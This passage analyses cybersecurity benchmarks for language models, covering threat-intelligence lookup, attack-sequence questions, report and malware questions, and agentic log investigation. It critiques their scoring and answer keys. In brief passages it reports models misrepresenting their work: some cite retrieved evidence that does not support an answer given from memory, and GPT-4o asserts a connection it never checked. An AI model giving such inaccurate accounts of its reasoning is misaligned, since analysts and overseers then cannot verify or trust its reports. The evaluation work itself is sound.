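Plain retrieval left the average unchanged at 54%, but the three models that scored below 50% from memory (LLaMA-3-8B, Phi-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku) all improved, and six of the seven stronger models got worse. GPT-5 fell from 83% to 74%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 63% to 56%. The scores are consistent with a test of 120 questions, so GPT-5's drop amounts to ten questions and could be chance, but the pattern across the models is more convincing. Poor search results can mislead a model that already knows the answer, and they do less harm to a model that would have got it wrong anyway.

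The search results were poor. *CTIArena* reports that plain retrieval found the correct technique for only 28% of the passages, and that 10% of the retrieved entries were correct. But *CTIConnect* reports that the correct entry was among the results 79% of the time across both report tasks. The 28% and 79% figures are hard to reconcile, although the models' scores on these tasks are the same in both papers.

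The method tailored to passages is called "Decompose-then-Retrieve". The model splits the passage into two to four behaviours, rewrites each in the catalogue's language and searches for it. It then selects the entries that fit and uses them to answer. This raised the average score to 60% and GPT-5's to 90%. All ten models except Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than they had from memory.

The published prompts suggest another reason for the improvement. With plain retrieval, the researchers told the model to answer based on the question and the retrieved evidence. With the tailored method, they told it that it could use its own knowledge instead if it was confident, and that it didn't have to choose one of the candidates. Some of GPT-5's recovery from 74% to 90% may therefore have come from permission to ignore bad search results. Testing plain retrieval with the same permission would show how much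 of the recovery it explains.

In *CTIArena*, even the tailored search found the correct technique for only 43% of passages on average. Each model wrote its own queries, so GPT-5's searches may have done better, but many of its correct answers probably came from memory.

The choice of model mattered much more here than for official links. With tailored retrieval, scores on passages and techniques ranged from 28% for LLaMA-3-8B to 90% for GPT-5. Cheng and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger model from each of four families. The larger model scored an average of 3.4 points higher on the linking tasks and 19.2 points higher on the two report tasks.

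They found a similar difference in how models use evidence when they analysed 100 selected questions. The strong models recognised good evidence more often and depended on it less. When the search found the correct entry, the two strong models (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4) answered correctly 89% of the time, compared with 61% for the two weak ones. When the search results were wrong, GPT-5 was still right 42% of the time, compared with 18% for LLaMA-3-8B.

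In the task of matching passages to weaknesses, one passage described a system that relied on a single factor for authentication (CWE-308). The search returned text about password policies, and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose CWE-521, Weak Password Requirements, or CWE-307, which is about unlimited login attempts. All three weaknesses concern logging in, so the search results looked relevant. But both answers were wrong, because a strong password and a limit on attempts would still leave the system with only one factor. Cheng and colleagues found this kind of error in about 8% of cases in this task.

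A model can understand a passage and still be marked wrong. In one passage, the operators of the CryptNet ransomware claim to steal data before encrypting it, and another group, Mallox, also uses "double extortion". The answer key lists only T1486, the technique for encryption, so a model that named a technique for stealing data would be marked wrong even though the passage also describes data theft.

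### Ordinary search cannot follow links in MITRE-QA

In MITRE-QA, Habibzadeh and colleagues test lookup with a graph of the catalogues. One of the benchmark's eight tasks, Structured Knowledge Retrieval, consists of 500 multiple-choice questions about links between entries. About 70% of the questions involve one hop, 20% two hops and 10% three.

The researchers classify this whole task as "single-hop", by which they mean that their system can answer each question by consulting one source once. Their "multi-hop" tasks need at least two consultations. Because a single graph query can follow several links, a three-link question can still be "single-hop", so the label doesn't reliably show how many relations a model has to connect.

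Their system, MITRE-SAGE, uses several copies of small open models from the Qwen2.5 family. For a question about links, it works like this:

1. A controlling model with 14 billion parameters decides whether to consult the graph, a collection of catalogue text or the web.
2. If it chooses the graph, a 7-billion-parameter model translates the request into Cypher, a language for querying graph databases.
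3. The database runs the query on a graph built from MITRE's catalogues and the NVD.
4. Another copy of the smaller model removes irrelevant results.
5. The controlling model decides whether it needs more evidence, then answers.

To find the techniques connected to CWE-798 through an attack pattern, the query would follow every link from CWE-798 to an attack pattern, then every link from those patterns to a technique. The results would include T1078.001. The database follows the links, so the language model doesn't need to know what a hard-coded credential or a default account is.

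The researchers compared this system with four models answering from memory and with an ordinary retrieval system. The retrieval system searched by keyword and by meaning, then passed the 20 best records to Qwen2.5-32B. The table includes two other multiple-choice tasks that help explain the results.

| Model or system | Following links | Identifying an entry from a description | Matching a detection rule to a technique |
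|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 31.0% | 62.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 28.2% | 36.0% | 41.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.8% | 34.6% | 36.8% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | 26.0% | 30.0% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B with ordinary retrieval | 22.8% | 94.7% | 54.0% |
| MITRE-SAGE | 89.0% | 85.2% | 65.2% |

The paper does not state how many options each question has. It is most likely four, because five of the six scores on following links are close to 25%. Random guessing on 500 four-option questions scores between 21.2% and 28.8% in 95% of attempts. Only GPT-4.1 and MITRE-SAGE are clearly outside that range.

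Corrected for guessing, GPT-4.1 scored 8%, ordinary retrieval −3% and MITRE-SAGE 85%. If the questions had five options, the corrected scores would be 14%, 4% and 86%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number of options. The margin of error is about 4 points for the two lower raw scores and 3 points for MITRE-SAGE's. Ordinary retrieval scored 5.4 points lower than the same model without retrieval, too small a difference to show that the search results did harm.

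Ordinary retrieval failed at following links but did best of all at identifying an entry from its description, scoring 94.7%. The search system stored each entry and its attributes as one record. GPT-4.1 wrote the identification questions from the same kind of record, so the right record was easy to find. A question about links may require information that isn't in the record most similar to the question.

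This shows the difference between finding an entry and following a relation more clearly than anything in CTIConnect, where plain retrieval reached 69% on attack patterns and techniques. The difference between the two benchmarks' results probably depends on what the searchable records contained.

The 89% score is less informative about long paths. MITRE-SAGE answered 445 questions correctly and missed 55. Only about 50 questions have three hops, so it could have missed all of them and still scored 89%. The researchers published no scores by number of hops. Since 350 questions have one hop, MITRE-SAGE must have correctly answered at least 95 of the 150 with two or three, so its accuracy on those 150 could be anywhere from 63% to 100%.

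### The same researchers wrote the test and the system

Habibzadeh and colleagues generated the questions about links by filling templates with entries and relations from MITRE's catalogues and the NVD, and built the system's graph from the same sources. Each question is in effect a graph query translated into English, which the system has to translate back. It will then find the answer in the graph even if the official link is wrong. The paper's second and third authors checked the questions by hand, with no one from outside the team involved.

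The system suits the test unusually well, though that doesn't make the result false. A graph is a sensible way to answer questions about links, and the researchers have published the questions for others to use. But they trained the model that writes the queries on 10,000 questions paired with Cypher queries, without explaining where those pairs came from. If the pairs used templates similar to the test's, the model had already seen questions of a similar form.

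The comparison also gives only MITRE-SAGE access to the graph. GPT-4.1 had to answer from memory, so its 31% score doesn't measure how well it would use the graph. The 58-point gap between the two mostly reflects this difference in access. Even a current leading model would score poorly if it had to recall arbitrary links, and would probably do very well if it could query the graph.

Habibzadeh and colleagues took the detection rules from a public collection of Sigma rules, not from the sources behind the graph. Sigma is an open format for describing suspicious activity in logs. The model reads a rule's title, description and detection logic and chooses the matching technique. GPT-4.1 scored 86.0% from memory, almost 21 points above MITRE-SAGE. It may have memorised some of the rules, since they are public and usually include their technique numbers. But it lost its lead only on tasks whose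 answers were in the records the other systems could search.

MITRE-SAGE uses much smaller models, so its lower score on detection rules doesn't mean that retrieval was harmful. It beat the larger Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 41.6% without retrieval. A strong model with access to the graph might well have scored highest, but the researchers did not test one.

Some of the benchmark's tasks call for a written answer, and their scores need care. In Threat Profiling, a model answers questions about an attacker group or a piece of malware, such as which techniques it uses. The researchers calculated correctness as

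correctness = 0.75 × factual score + 0.25 × similarity

where similarity measures how close the answer's overall meaning is to the reference answer. GPT-4.1 had a correctness of 15.6% and a similarity of 54.3%. Its factual score was therefore only (0.156 − 0.25 × 0.543) / 0.75, or about 3%. MITRE-SAGE's was about 42%. Most of GPT-4.1's apparent correctness came from writing about the right subject, and even the system with access to the graph was far from complete.

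### What an analyst needs beyond lookup

A near-perfect score on official links shows that a system can find the relevant record and report what is in it. This is useful because these benchmarks show that models are unreliable at recalling technique numbers, and invented numbers would waste an analyst's time. But the achievement is modest, since a short program that reads the CAPEC file and prints the recorded techniques for a given attack pattern would score close to 100% without a language model.

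A language model is useful when the question doesn't include an identifier or the catalogues have no link to find. Analysts usually start with a description or a log entry rather than an identifier, and most attack patterns have no official link to any technique. Lookup also can't show whether a recorded link fits the case, which was the problem with the Dell flaw. Matching report passages to techniques is closer to what analysts do, and the average score on that task was 60% even with the best retrieval method.

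Analysts also need to be able to check the answer. In *CTIArena*, Cheng and colleagues examined the models' reasoning and found that about 3% of all predictions were correct but cited retrieved evidence that didn't support them. GPT-4o did this most often, in 7% of its predictions. In these cases, the model had answered from memory but presented the answer as the result of a search. A benchmark that scores only the identifier gives these answers full marks, even though an analyst couldn't verify them from the cited evidence.

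*CTI-Rationale*, a dataset on Hugging Face, contains the kind of information that would allow stricter scoring. Experts matched passages about threats to ATT&CK techniques and recorded a short reason for each match, along with similar techniques they had ruled out. For the attack that locks users out of their accounts, the reason might be that the attacker removes access without deleting anything or learning a password. A model that gave that reason and explained why a password-guessing technique fits less well would show more understanding than one that found "T1531" in a field of the CAPEC record.

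## Tests built from threat reports

Threat reports, the prose accounts of attacks that security companies publish, describe what a particular attacker did first and how one step made the next possible, which no catalogue records. Two benchmarks from 2025 test whether models can infer these relations. The questions in AttackSeqBench are about what probably happened before or after a given step. In CyberSOCEval, a model has to draw conclusions from a whole report or from the logs of a piece of malware. Both require more than CTIConnect's tasks on report passages, where a model only has to match a described behaviour with a catalogue entry.

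### How AttackSeqBench turns reports into questions

*AttackSeqBench* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025, revised March 2026) starts from 408 threat reports by vendors including Microsoft and Cisco. The researchers made the questions in four steps:

1. A system based on a language model extracts the tactics, techniques and procedures from each report. A procedure is one concrete action, such as a piece of malware contacting a particular server.
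2. The system writes an outline of the attack, with a paragraph for each tactic, in sequence.
3. GPT-4o writes a question about one tactic, technique or group of procedures. The question describes the steps before or after it, but not the step itself.
4. GPT-4o discards questions that the outline doesn't support, scores the rest on qualities such as clarity and logic, and rewrites them. After two rounds, only questions with full marks remain.

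The last step reduced 9,737 questions to 6,249. The examples below are adapted from the ones Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4o as a guide. They are about the hacking group Ke3chang, which broke in through compromised VPN accounts and later added a "Run key", a Windows setting that starts a program at every login.

| Type | Example | Answer | Questions | Chance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactic | Which tactic probably came between the break-in and the Run key? | Execution | 1,697 | 25% |
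| Technique | Which technique probably came between them? | T1059, Command and Scripting Interpreter | 1,917 | 25% |
| Procedure | Is the malware likely to have run commands on the command line between them? | Yes | 2,635 | 50% |

Ma and colleagues define the sequences by the "logical order" of the tactics in ATT&CK, not by the times of events. ATT&CK lists Initial Access, Execution and Persistence one after another, so a model that knows this list can answer the first question without knowing anything about Ke3chang. GPT-4o had four example tactic questions to imitate, and in all four, ATT&CK lists the right answer next to another tactic in the question.

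The wrong options are chosen more carefully. In a technique question, one serves the right tactic but isn't in the sequence, one is in the sequence under another tactic, and one is unrelated. Because the attacker used two of the options, a model can't succeed just by picking a technique that the attacker used. But if the extraction system missed a technique in the report, that technique can appear as a wrong option even though it is correct.

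### A question about firmware malware

CosmicStrand is malware that hides in a computer's firmware, which runs before the operating system. In one procedure question, CosmicStrand has already fetched its final payload from a web domain. The question is whether the malware is likely to generate network traffic through the Transport Device Interface "only before" it redirects a firmware driver to the attacker's code during startup. The correct answer is "no".

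A model can work out that the redirection must come before the network traffic, because the driver runs before Windows starts and the Transport Device Interface is part of Windows.

The same reasoning casts doubt on the sequence behind the question, which Ma and colleagues give as fetching the payload, redirecting the driver and then generating traffic. Malware can't fetch anything from a web domain without generating traffic, and CosmicStrand's code probably can't run in Windows until the redirected driver has launched it. A more plausible order is redirecting the driver, generating traffic and then fetching the payload. The answer "no" is right under either order, but the answer key would probably have been wrong for a question about when the payload arrived.

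The wording of a question can also hint at its answer. Ma and colleagues made the "no" questions by altering "yes" questions. In some they substituted a procedure from outside the attack, and in others they changed "before" to "only after" or "after" to "only before". The published scores imply that the answer to about 46% of the procedure questions is "yes". If half of the "no" questions contain "only" and no other questions do, a program that answers "no" to questions containing "only" and "yes" to the rest would score about 73%, slightly above the best model's 71.6%.

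### Scores with and without an outline

Ma and colleagues tested twelve models under three conditions. In one, the model saw only the question. In another, it also saw the outline of the attack, without the paragraph on the tactic that contained the answer. In the third, it saw the question and three passages retrieved from ATT&CK. No condition included the report itself. The outline condition tests whether a model can infer a missing step from the steps around it. Analysts need to do this when logs have gaps, but often more than one step could fill a gap.

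The table shows seven of the models. The last three are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Tactic, question only | Tactic, with outline | Technique, question only | Technique, with outline | Procedure, question only | Procedure, with outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.1% | 44.7% | 61.2% | 55.7% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
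| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.0% | 62.0% | 71.0% | 72.7% | 62.7% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.4% | 64.8% | 68.4% | 70.2% | 54.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4o | 57.1% | 55.4% | 69.8% | 60.4% | 67.7% | 58.9% |
| R1 (Qwen2.5-32B) | 57.9% | 59.4% | 62.7% | 65.7% | 62.3% | 70.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 34.4% | 52.4% | 39.5% | 52.2% | 57.5% | 70.1% |
| o3-mini | 55.4% | 52.7% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 69.1% | 68.5% |

The outline helped ten of the twelve models on procedures, but only six on tactics and seven on techniques. Some changes are too small to interpret because each score has a margin of error of about 2 points.

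GPT-4o's large drops with the outline are probably an error. In a separate breakdown by tactic, its lowest procedure score with the outline is 61.7%, so its overall score can't be 58.9%.

The passages from ATT&CK rarely helped. Ma and colleagues examined 100 technique questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly without the passages and incorrectly with them. In 59, the model contradicted retrieved text that was correct, and in 32 it relied too heavily on the text. ATT&CK describes what attackers do in general and gives some examples, so it often isn't enough to determine what a particular attacker did next.

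Scores also varied widely by tactic. With the outline, four models averaged 70% on questions whose answer was Command and Control, but 30% when it was Privilege Escalation. o3-mini scored 14% on the Privilege Escalation questions, well below chance. Some of these questions may have had two defensible answers, because ATT&CK lists many techniques under both Persistence and Privilege Escalation, and one distractor is always a neighbouring tactic from the sequence.

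### Why reasoning models did no better

The fairest comparison is between Qwen2.5-32B and R1 (Qwen2.5-32B), the same model after further training on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning version scored lower on all three tasks, with and without the outline. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overthinking. On the CosmicStrand question, for example, the original model answered correctly. The reasoning version's output included the fact that firmware runs before the operating system, but the model then repeatedly reconsidered the phrase "only before" and incorrectly answered "yes".

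The main tests limited each answer to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), which may have cut off some of the reasoning models before they reached an answer. This could explain part of the difference. In a separate test on tactics, raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens improved the accuracy of R1 (Qwen2.5-32B) by 17%, while raising it further to 8,192 made almost no difference.

The best procedure score without the outline came from a reasoning model, o3-mini. Ma and colleagues credit reasoning for such models' success on "no" questions, but o3-mini also answered "no" more readily:

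| Model, question only | Correct when the answer is "yes" | Correct when the answer is "no" | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 44.3% | 69.5% |
| o3-mini | 76.1% | 63.0% | 69.6% |

The averages are almost identical, so o3-mini was no better at telling likely procedures from unlikely ones. It scored higher overall because slightly more than half of the answers are "no".

### How well experts did on AttackSeqBench

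Three security experts answered and rated a sample of 35 questions from each of four groups (tactics, techniques, "yes" procedures and "no" procedures). Their quality ratings averaged 4.4 to 4.6 out of 5 on each criterion, but their answers matched the key only 51% of the time on tactics, 71% on techniques and 64% on procedures.

The best models scored higher than the experts on all three tasks. With 35 questions, the margin of error on the experts' tactic score is about 17 points, so this doesn't prove the models are better. But the scores don't support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that the questions are harder for models than for experts. They based it on GPT-4o rating the questions' quality lower than the experts did, which isn't evidence of who answers them better.

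The experts may have missed questions because the answer key was wrong or arbitrary. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that attack sequences have no gold standard, since practitioners reconstruct them in different ways. One of their examples of a model error illustrates the problem. The task was to name the technique that probably helped to run a backdoor, FinalBot.exe, after the attackers checked for antivirus software and before they added a Run registry key. The answer key lists T1129, Shared Modules.

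In one run, GPT-4o chose T1574, Hijack Execution Flow. Its answer cited the attackers' use of DLL sideloading, in which a legitimate program loads a malicious library, and ATT&CK's classification of sideloading under T1574. Ma and colleagues count the answer as wrong because ATT&CK didn't list T1574 under the tactic Execution, but the question doesn't mention that tactic. In another run, GPT-4o chose T1129, Shared Modules, which they count as right, although its answer cited no evidence that the attackers had used shared modules.

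### CyberSOCEval's questions about reports and malware

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, gives models the original reports and logs. "SOC" stands for security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's systems for attacks. The benchmark has 588 questions about 45 threat reports from CrowdStrike and US government agencies, and 609 questions about logs made by running malware in an isolated test environment.

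The researchers generated some of the report questions from a list of security topics. They based others on relations, as follows:

1. A Llama model reads each page of a report and extracts paths, such as an attacker that uses a piece of malware that exploits a vulnerability.
2. The model writes questions that combine several paths. Its instructions call for at least three hops and for security expertise that the paths don't supply.
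3. The model checks each question against the paths and improves or replaces it if necessary.
4. Security experts check every question and edit it if needed.

A typical question asks how a piece of malware's use of a vulnerability affects a particular industry. To answer, a model has to connect the malware to the vulnerability and the vulnerability to the systems the industry uses. Deason and colleagues break down scores by the source of the threat report but not by how they generated the question, so the results don't show how well models handle the relation-based questions.

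The malware questions depend on events in a log, such as one program starting another or contacting a server, though some may not need the log. In a shortened example that the researchers wrote as an illustration, one question asks which Windows function is most indicative of process injection. A model can answer that from memory.

The researchers also cut the logs down to their main fields, and no model's score changed significantly. They take this as a sign that models can find the relevant evidence in a long log. Scores would also stay about the same if many questions didn't depend on the log's details.

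### Exact match and partial credit

Many of the questions have more than one correct option. Of the 588 about reports, 201 have one, 256 have two and 131 have three or more. The main score, exact match, gives no credit for a partly correct answer. A second score, Jaccard similarity, gives partial credit:

Jaccard = options both chosen and correct / options chosen, correct or both

Here is an invented question about the Dell case, "What did the attackers do on the appliance?", with six options:

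- A: used a default password
- B: sent a phishing email
- C: installed a web shell
- D: altered a startup script
- E: encrypted files for ransom
- F: flooded the appliance with requests

The correct options are A, C and D. If a model chooses A, C and E, its exact-match score is 0. Its Jaccard score is 50% (2/4), because two of its choices (A and C) are correct and four options (A, C, D and E) are chosen or correct. A model that chose all six options, ruling none out, would also get 50% (3/6).

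Random guessing rarely earns credit under exact-match scoring. Deason and colleagues calculate that it would score about 1.7% on the report questions, or 2.9% if the guesser always chose two options. Partial credit has a much higher baseline. If every question has six options, a model that always chooses all of them gets an average Jaccard score of 32%.

Exact-match scoring can also understate a model's competence. On the report questions, models scored between 43% and 53%. A model that judged each of six options correctly 88% of the time, independently of the others, would get all six right 46% of the time (0.88⁶). On the malware questions, which the researchers calculate have up to nine options, models scored between 23% and 34%. The same accuracy per option would give 32% on a question with nine options (0.88⁹), so the individual options in the malware questions may be little harder to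 judge. This comparison is rough because judgements about options in the same question aren't independent.

### Text, page images and later models

The scores of 43% to 53% come from tests in which models saw each page of a report as an image. When Deason and colleagues supplied the extracted text instead, every model's score rose by 5 to 10 points. Supplying both gave about the same results as text alone, sometimes slightly worse. Some of the errors with images therefore came from misreading the page rather than failing to connect the events on it.

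Reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 didn't have the large advantage they have in mathematics and coding. Deason and colleagues suggest they may need more training on security reasoning.

The study predates GPT-5 and Claude 4, so its scores are a poor guide to current models. The 2026 tests of CyberPal 2.0 on the report questions covered only small models.

People have checked these answer keys more than AttackSeqBench's, but the keys still depend on judgement. The prompts ask for questions about professional decisions, such as which defence is best, and experts can disagree about those. The researchers acknowledge that using Llama models to write the questions may favour other Llama models. They also tried to add a task in which models would extract entities and relations from reports, but one obstacle was that the correct way to map a report's contents was too subjective.

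### How far experts agree on the techniques in a report

Büchel, Paladini and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 40 published works on automatically extracting techniques from threat reports, and tested the main methods under the same conditions. They found that all the methods seemed to hit a performance limit, which they attribute more to small datasets and ambiguity in ATT&CK than to weak models. For example, "the attacker modified the Windows Registry" could describe T1112, Modify Registry, or T1547.001, which covers registry changes that make a program start automatically. The right choice depends on the attacker's purpose, which a single sentence may not reveal even to an expert.

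In one of their two test datasets, *AnnoCTR* (Lange, Müller and colleagues, 2024), two experts often chose different techniques for the same report. One annotator labelled 120 reports, and a second, with five years of professional experience, independently labelled nine of them. The average F1 between their sets of techniques for each report was only 54%. About two thirds of the dataset's technique labels are for behaviour that the text implies without naming the technique, which leaves room for interpretation. Lange and colleagues point out that the second annotator had no long training phase, so the figure probably understates the agreement that experts could reach.

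Agreement of 54% limits what a score can mean. If the first annotator's labels are the key, a model as good as the second annotator will score about 54%. A perfect model would do better, but not much better. Suppose each expert gives the right label with probability *q*, and they rarely make the same mistake. They will then agree about *q*² of the time. Treating the F1 of 54% as a rate of agreement gives

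*q* = √0.54 ≈ 0.73

A perfect model would match the answer key only when the key was right, about 73% of the time. A model that scored 90% would probably have learned the annotator's habits as well as the techniques. The same limit applies to CTIBench's technique-extraction task to the extent that its labels are equally uncertain.

Other studies report higher agreement, measured with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance in the same way as the formula for guessing. In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two researchers judged whether labels already assigned to 25 reports were correct. Their kappa, calculated with partial credit for near agreement, was 0.67 for techniques and 0.62 for relations between entities. Checking a proposed label is easier than choosing one from hundreds, so these figures may overstate how well experts would agree if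 they chose the labels themselves. *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.68 across 114 techniques, but 43% of them fell below the study's quality threshold of 0.7.

Newer models still have this problem. In *Modeling Semantic Ambiguity* (Meng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 reached an average F1 of 34.7% across techniques on sentences labelled by experts. Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model, rose from 11.1% to 39.1% when the researchers gave it notes on how to tell similar techniques apart, which they had generated from ATT&CK's definitions and labelled examples. The smaller model's low score therefore came partly from not knowing how ATT&CK separates similar techniques, which is different from misunderstanding the attack.

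Multiple-choice questions avoid some of this ambiguity because they exclude most of the alternatives, but AttackSeqBench deliberately includes a distractor from the same tactic as the correct answer. *Beyond Single Reports* (2026) found that a third of extraction errors were confusions between similar techniques, and about 79% of those confusions were between techniques that share a tactic. Some of the same-tactic distractors in AttackSeqBench are therefore probably defensible answers.

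### Answering from memory of a famous attack

AttackSeqBench's questions often name the attacker or the malware, and the reports behind them are public. Without an outline, Qwen2.5-32B scored 71% on techniques, or 61% after correction for guessing. It may have drawn on training data about these attacks, on general patterns in what attackers do next, or on cues in the wording and options. Adding the outline raised the score by less than 2 points, so most of the score didn't depend on being given details of the attack beyond those in the question.

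A model could also recall the answer from ATT&CK itself, without having seen the original report. ATT&CK's entries include examples of what named groups have done, such as Ke3chang running commands on the command line. Removing the groups' names would make such facts harder to recall, but a distinctive domain or file name could still identify the attack.

CyberSOCEval gives models the threat report, but its questions also require outside knowledge. Some require a model to identify an attacker that the report doesn't name. Deason and colleagues didn't publish scores for models tested without the reports, so we can't tell how much the reports help.

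One question asks how attackers first reached victims of ChromeLoader, malware that infects Macs. The answer is in a picture of a tweet with malicious QR codes. All six models tested answered correctly from the page images. From the text alone, which omits the picture, only o3 answered correctly. Its training data may have covered the attack, or it may have inferred the answer from the rest of the report or guessed. When the models received both text and images, only three answered correctly, so the others apparently relied on the text and did not use the picture.

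Remembering threat reports can also lower a model's score. *Beyond Single Reports* found that combining several reports on the same campaign improved coverage of its techniques by about 26% over single reports, because one report rarely covers everything. A model that remembers the other reports may choose a technique that the attacker used but the report in the question doesn't mention. Under exact match, that extra choice would reduce its score for the question to zero.

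## ExCyTIn-Bench and other tests of investigation in logs

The writer of a threat report has already selected the important events and connected them. An analyst who starts from logs has to find those events among many thousands of harmless ones. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do this. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells the security products that generated many of the logs. The model acts as an agent, querying a database, reading the result and deciding what to query next.

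### The company and its logs

Alpine Ski House is a fictional company that Microsoft uses to demonstrate its security products. It has accounts, computers, email and cloud services like those of a real customer, with simulated everyday activity in the background. The researchers carried out eight attacks on it, each based on a real one. They include ransomware, business email fraud and the manipulation of financial data in SAP, a business software package. The shortest lasted 11 minutes and the longest more than five days.

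The logs fill 57 tables, including one for sign-ins, one for emails and one for the programs that ran on each computer. Each table has between 8 and 139 columns, and the agent has to look up the column names itself. The database for each attack contains about 365,000 rows on average.

Some tables contain alerts, which are records that security products create when they detect something suspicious. Each alert lists the entities involved, such as an account, a computer, a file or an internet address.

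### From an incident graph to a question

The researchers turned each attack into an incident graph. Its nodes are alerts and entities, and each alert is linked to every entity it lists. Alerts connect to each other only through entities they share. Analysts work in much the same way, going from an alert to the account involved, then to other alerts about that account.

The researchers used the graph to make questions as follows:

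1. A program picks a start alert and an end alert.
2. From the start alert, it takes two entities that are as far as possible from the end alert. These become background for the question.
3. From the end alert, it takes an entity that is as far as possible from the start alert. This is the answer.
4. A language model writes a question that describes the start alert and asks for the answer.
5. The program finds the shortest path from the start alert to the answer, and the language model turns the path into a step-by-step solution.

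Choosing distant entities helps keep the connecting entity out of the question, so the agent has to find it. The method produced 7,542 questions, and 589 of them make up the test. Of these, 46 have one hop, 413 have three, and the other 130 have five or more.

The answer key doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what the attacker did, which avoids the disagreements between experts that affect tests built from threat reports. But the graph links alerts that list the same account without recording whether one event caused the other. It also omits anything the detection products missed.

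### One question, query by query

In one question, someone signed in from the anonymous IP address 170.54.121.63 on 17 July 2024. The agent has to give the SID (the unique identifier Windows gives an account) of the account involved in a suspicious inbox rule. Attackers who take over a mailbox often add a rule that hides or forwards messages.

The path has three hops:

sign-in alert → user ID → inbox-rule alert → SID

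The reference solution takes two steps, finding the user ID and then using it to find the SID. GPT-4o took 15 queries. It listed the tables, then searched the sign-ins using a column name that didn't exist. After looking up the correct name, it searched for the exact time, found nothing, and widened the search to the whole day, which gave it the user ID. It then searched two tables of email records, found a message to the user, and used the message's number to find an alert that listed the SID.

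Nine of the 15 queries only listed tables or columns, caused an error or returned nothing. Most of the work therefore went into learning how the database was organised, which takes little knowledge of attacks.

The alert GPT-4o found was about a click on a malicious link, not an inbox rule. The model never looked for the rule, but its answer stated that the SID belonged to the account involved in the rule. The answer was correct because the same user was involved in both events. Wu and colleagues present this run as evidence that the benchmark allows different search strategies. The run also shows that an agent can get full marks without confirming the connection in the question.

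### How the reward works

A correct answer earns a reward of 1. If the answer is wrong, the agent can still earn credit for each intermediate step of the reference solution that appears in it. The last step before the answer is worth 0.4, the one before that 0.4² = 0.16, and so on. For the inbox-rule question, the possible rewards are:

| What the agent submits | Reward |
|---|---|
| The correct SID | 1 |
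| A wrong SID with the correct user ID | 0.4 |
| A wrong SID alone | 0 |
| Nothing before it runs out of turns | 0 |

A seven-hop question has four steps. An agent that reported the first three but not the answer would earn 0.064 + 0.16 + 0.4 = 0.624, and one that reported only the first would earn 0.064.

The benchmark checks only the submitted answer, not the agent's queries, so an agent that finds the user ID but leaves it out of a wrong answer gets no credit for finding it. The trade publication SC Media, however, describes the benchmark as crediting appropriate steps instead of grading only the conclusion.

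Partial credit seems to be rare in practice, so the benchmark works much like a test that marks each answer right or wrong. On the 11 questions about one of the attacks, 17 of the 19 models earned a whole number of points. Claude Opus 4.5 earned 8.4, which is consistent with eight correct answers and one partial credit.

GPT-4o grades the answers because agents often don't follow the required format. The researchers checked 163 results by hand and found no grading errors. The grading is lenient in that an agent that names two accounts gets full marks if either is right. Security experts the researchers consulted considered a shortlist of two useful enough to count.

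### Scores from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5

When Microsoft (2025) announced the benchmark in October 2025, GPT-5 led with an average reward of 56.2%. The 2026 paper adds newer models:

| Model | Average reward |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.3% |
| o4-mini | 36.8% |
| o3 | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.7% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.6% |

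The margin of error is up to 4 points, so the top three are nearly tied. They all date from 2025, so current models would probably do better.

GPT-5 scored 56.2% on ExCyTIn-Bench with its high reasoning setting but only 37.5% with its low one, according to SC Media. Both settings use the same model, so missing knowledge can't explain the difference of almost 19 points. On AttackSeqBench, extra reasoning brought no clear benefit. Reasoning is more useful to an agent, which has to plan searches and recover from failed ones.

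Longer paths weren't consistently harder. The average reward across models fell from 35% on one-hop questions to 25% on three-hop and 24% on five-hop questions, then rose to 33% on seven-hop questions. There are only 31 seven-hop questions, so the rise may be due to chance. Wu and colleagues suggest the raw logs may also contain shortcuts that the graph doesn't show. An agent doesn't have to follow the path in the answer key, as GPT-4o showed when it reached the SID through a malicious link.

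### Changing the database and the instructions

The researchers also tested GPT-4o on the same questions under different conditions, with at most 15 turns:

| Condition | Average reward |
|---|---|
| All tables for the attack | 26.0% |
| Alert tables removed | 21.3% |
| Only the alert tables | 45.9% |
| All tables for the full 44 days | 24.8% |
| All tables for the attack, with three worked examples | 35.4% |
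| All tables for the attack, with rules learned from earlier runs and similar examples | 39.0% |

GPT-4o's score rose by 20 points when it had only the alert tables, which the researchers had used to build the questions. The questions and the links between events stayed the same, but the agent had fewer tables to search. Much of GPT-4o's difficulty was therefore in finding the right table, though it still failed more than half the time with only the relevant ones.

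By comparison, adding the other attacks and the days between them made little difference. The full log has 14.3 million rows, but the questions usually include a time, so an agent can ignore most of the rows.

The worked examples raised the score by 9 points. They show an agent listing the tables, checking the column names and moving from one table to the next, so an agent mainly learns from them how to use this database. The rules learned from earlier runs contain similar advice, such as staying within the time of the incident.

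GPT-4o's average reward also rose with repeated attempts, from about 29% on one attempt to 62% when the researchers counted the best of ten. GPT-4o could evidently find many of the answers that it missed on a typical attempt. However, 62% is an upper limit, because an analyst wouldn't have the answer key to pick the best attempt.

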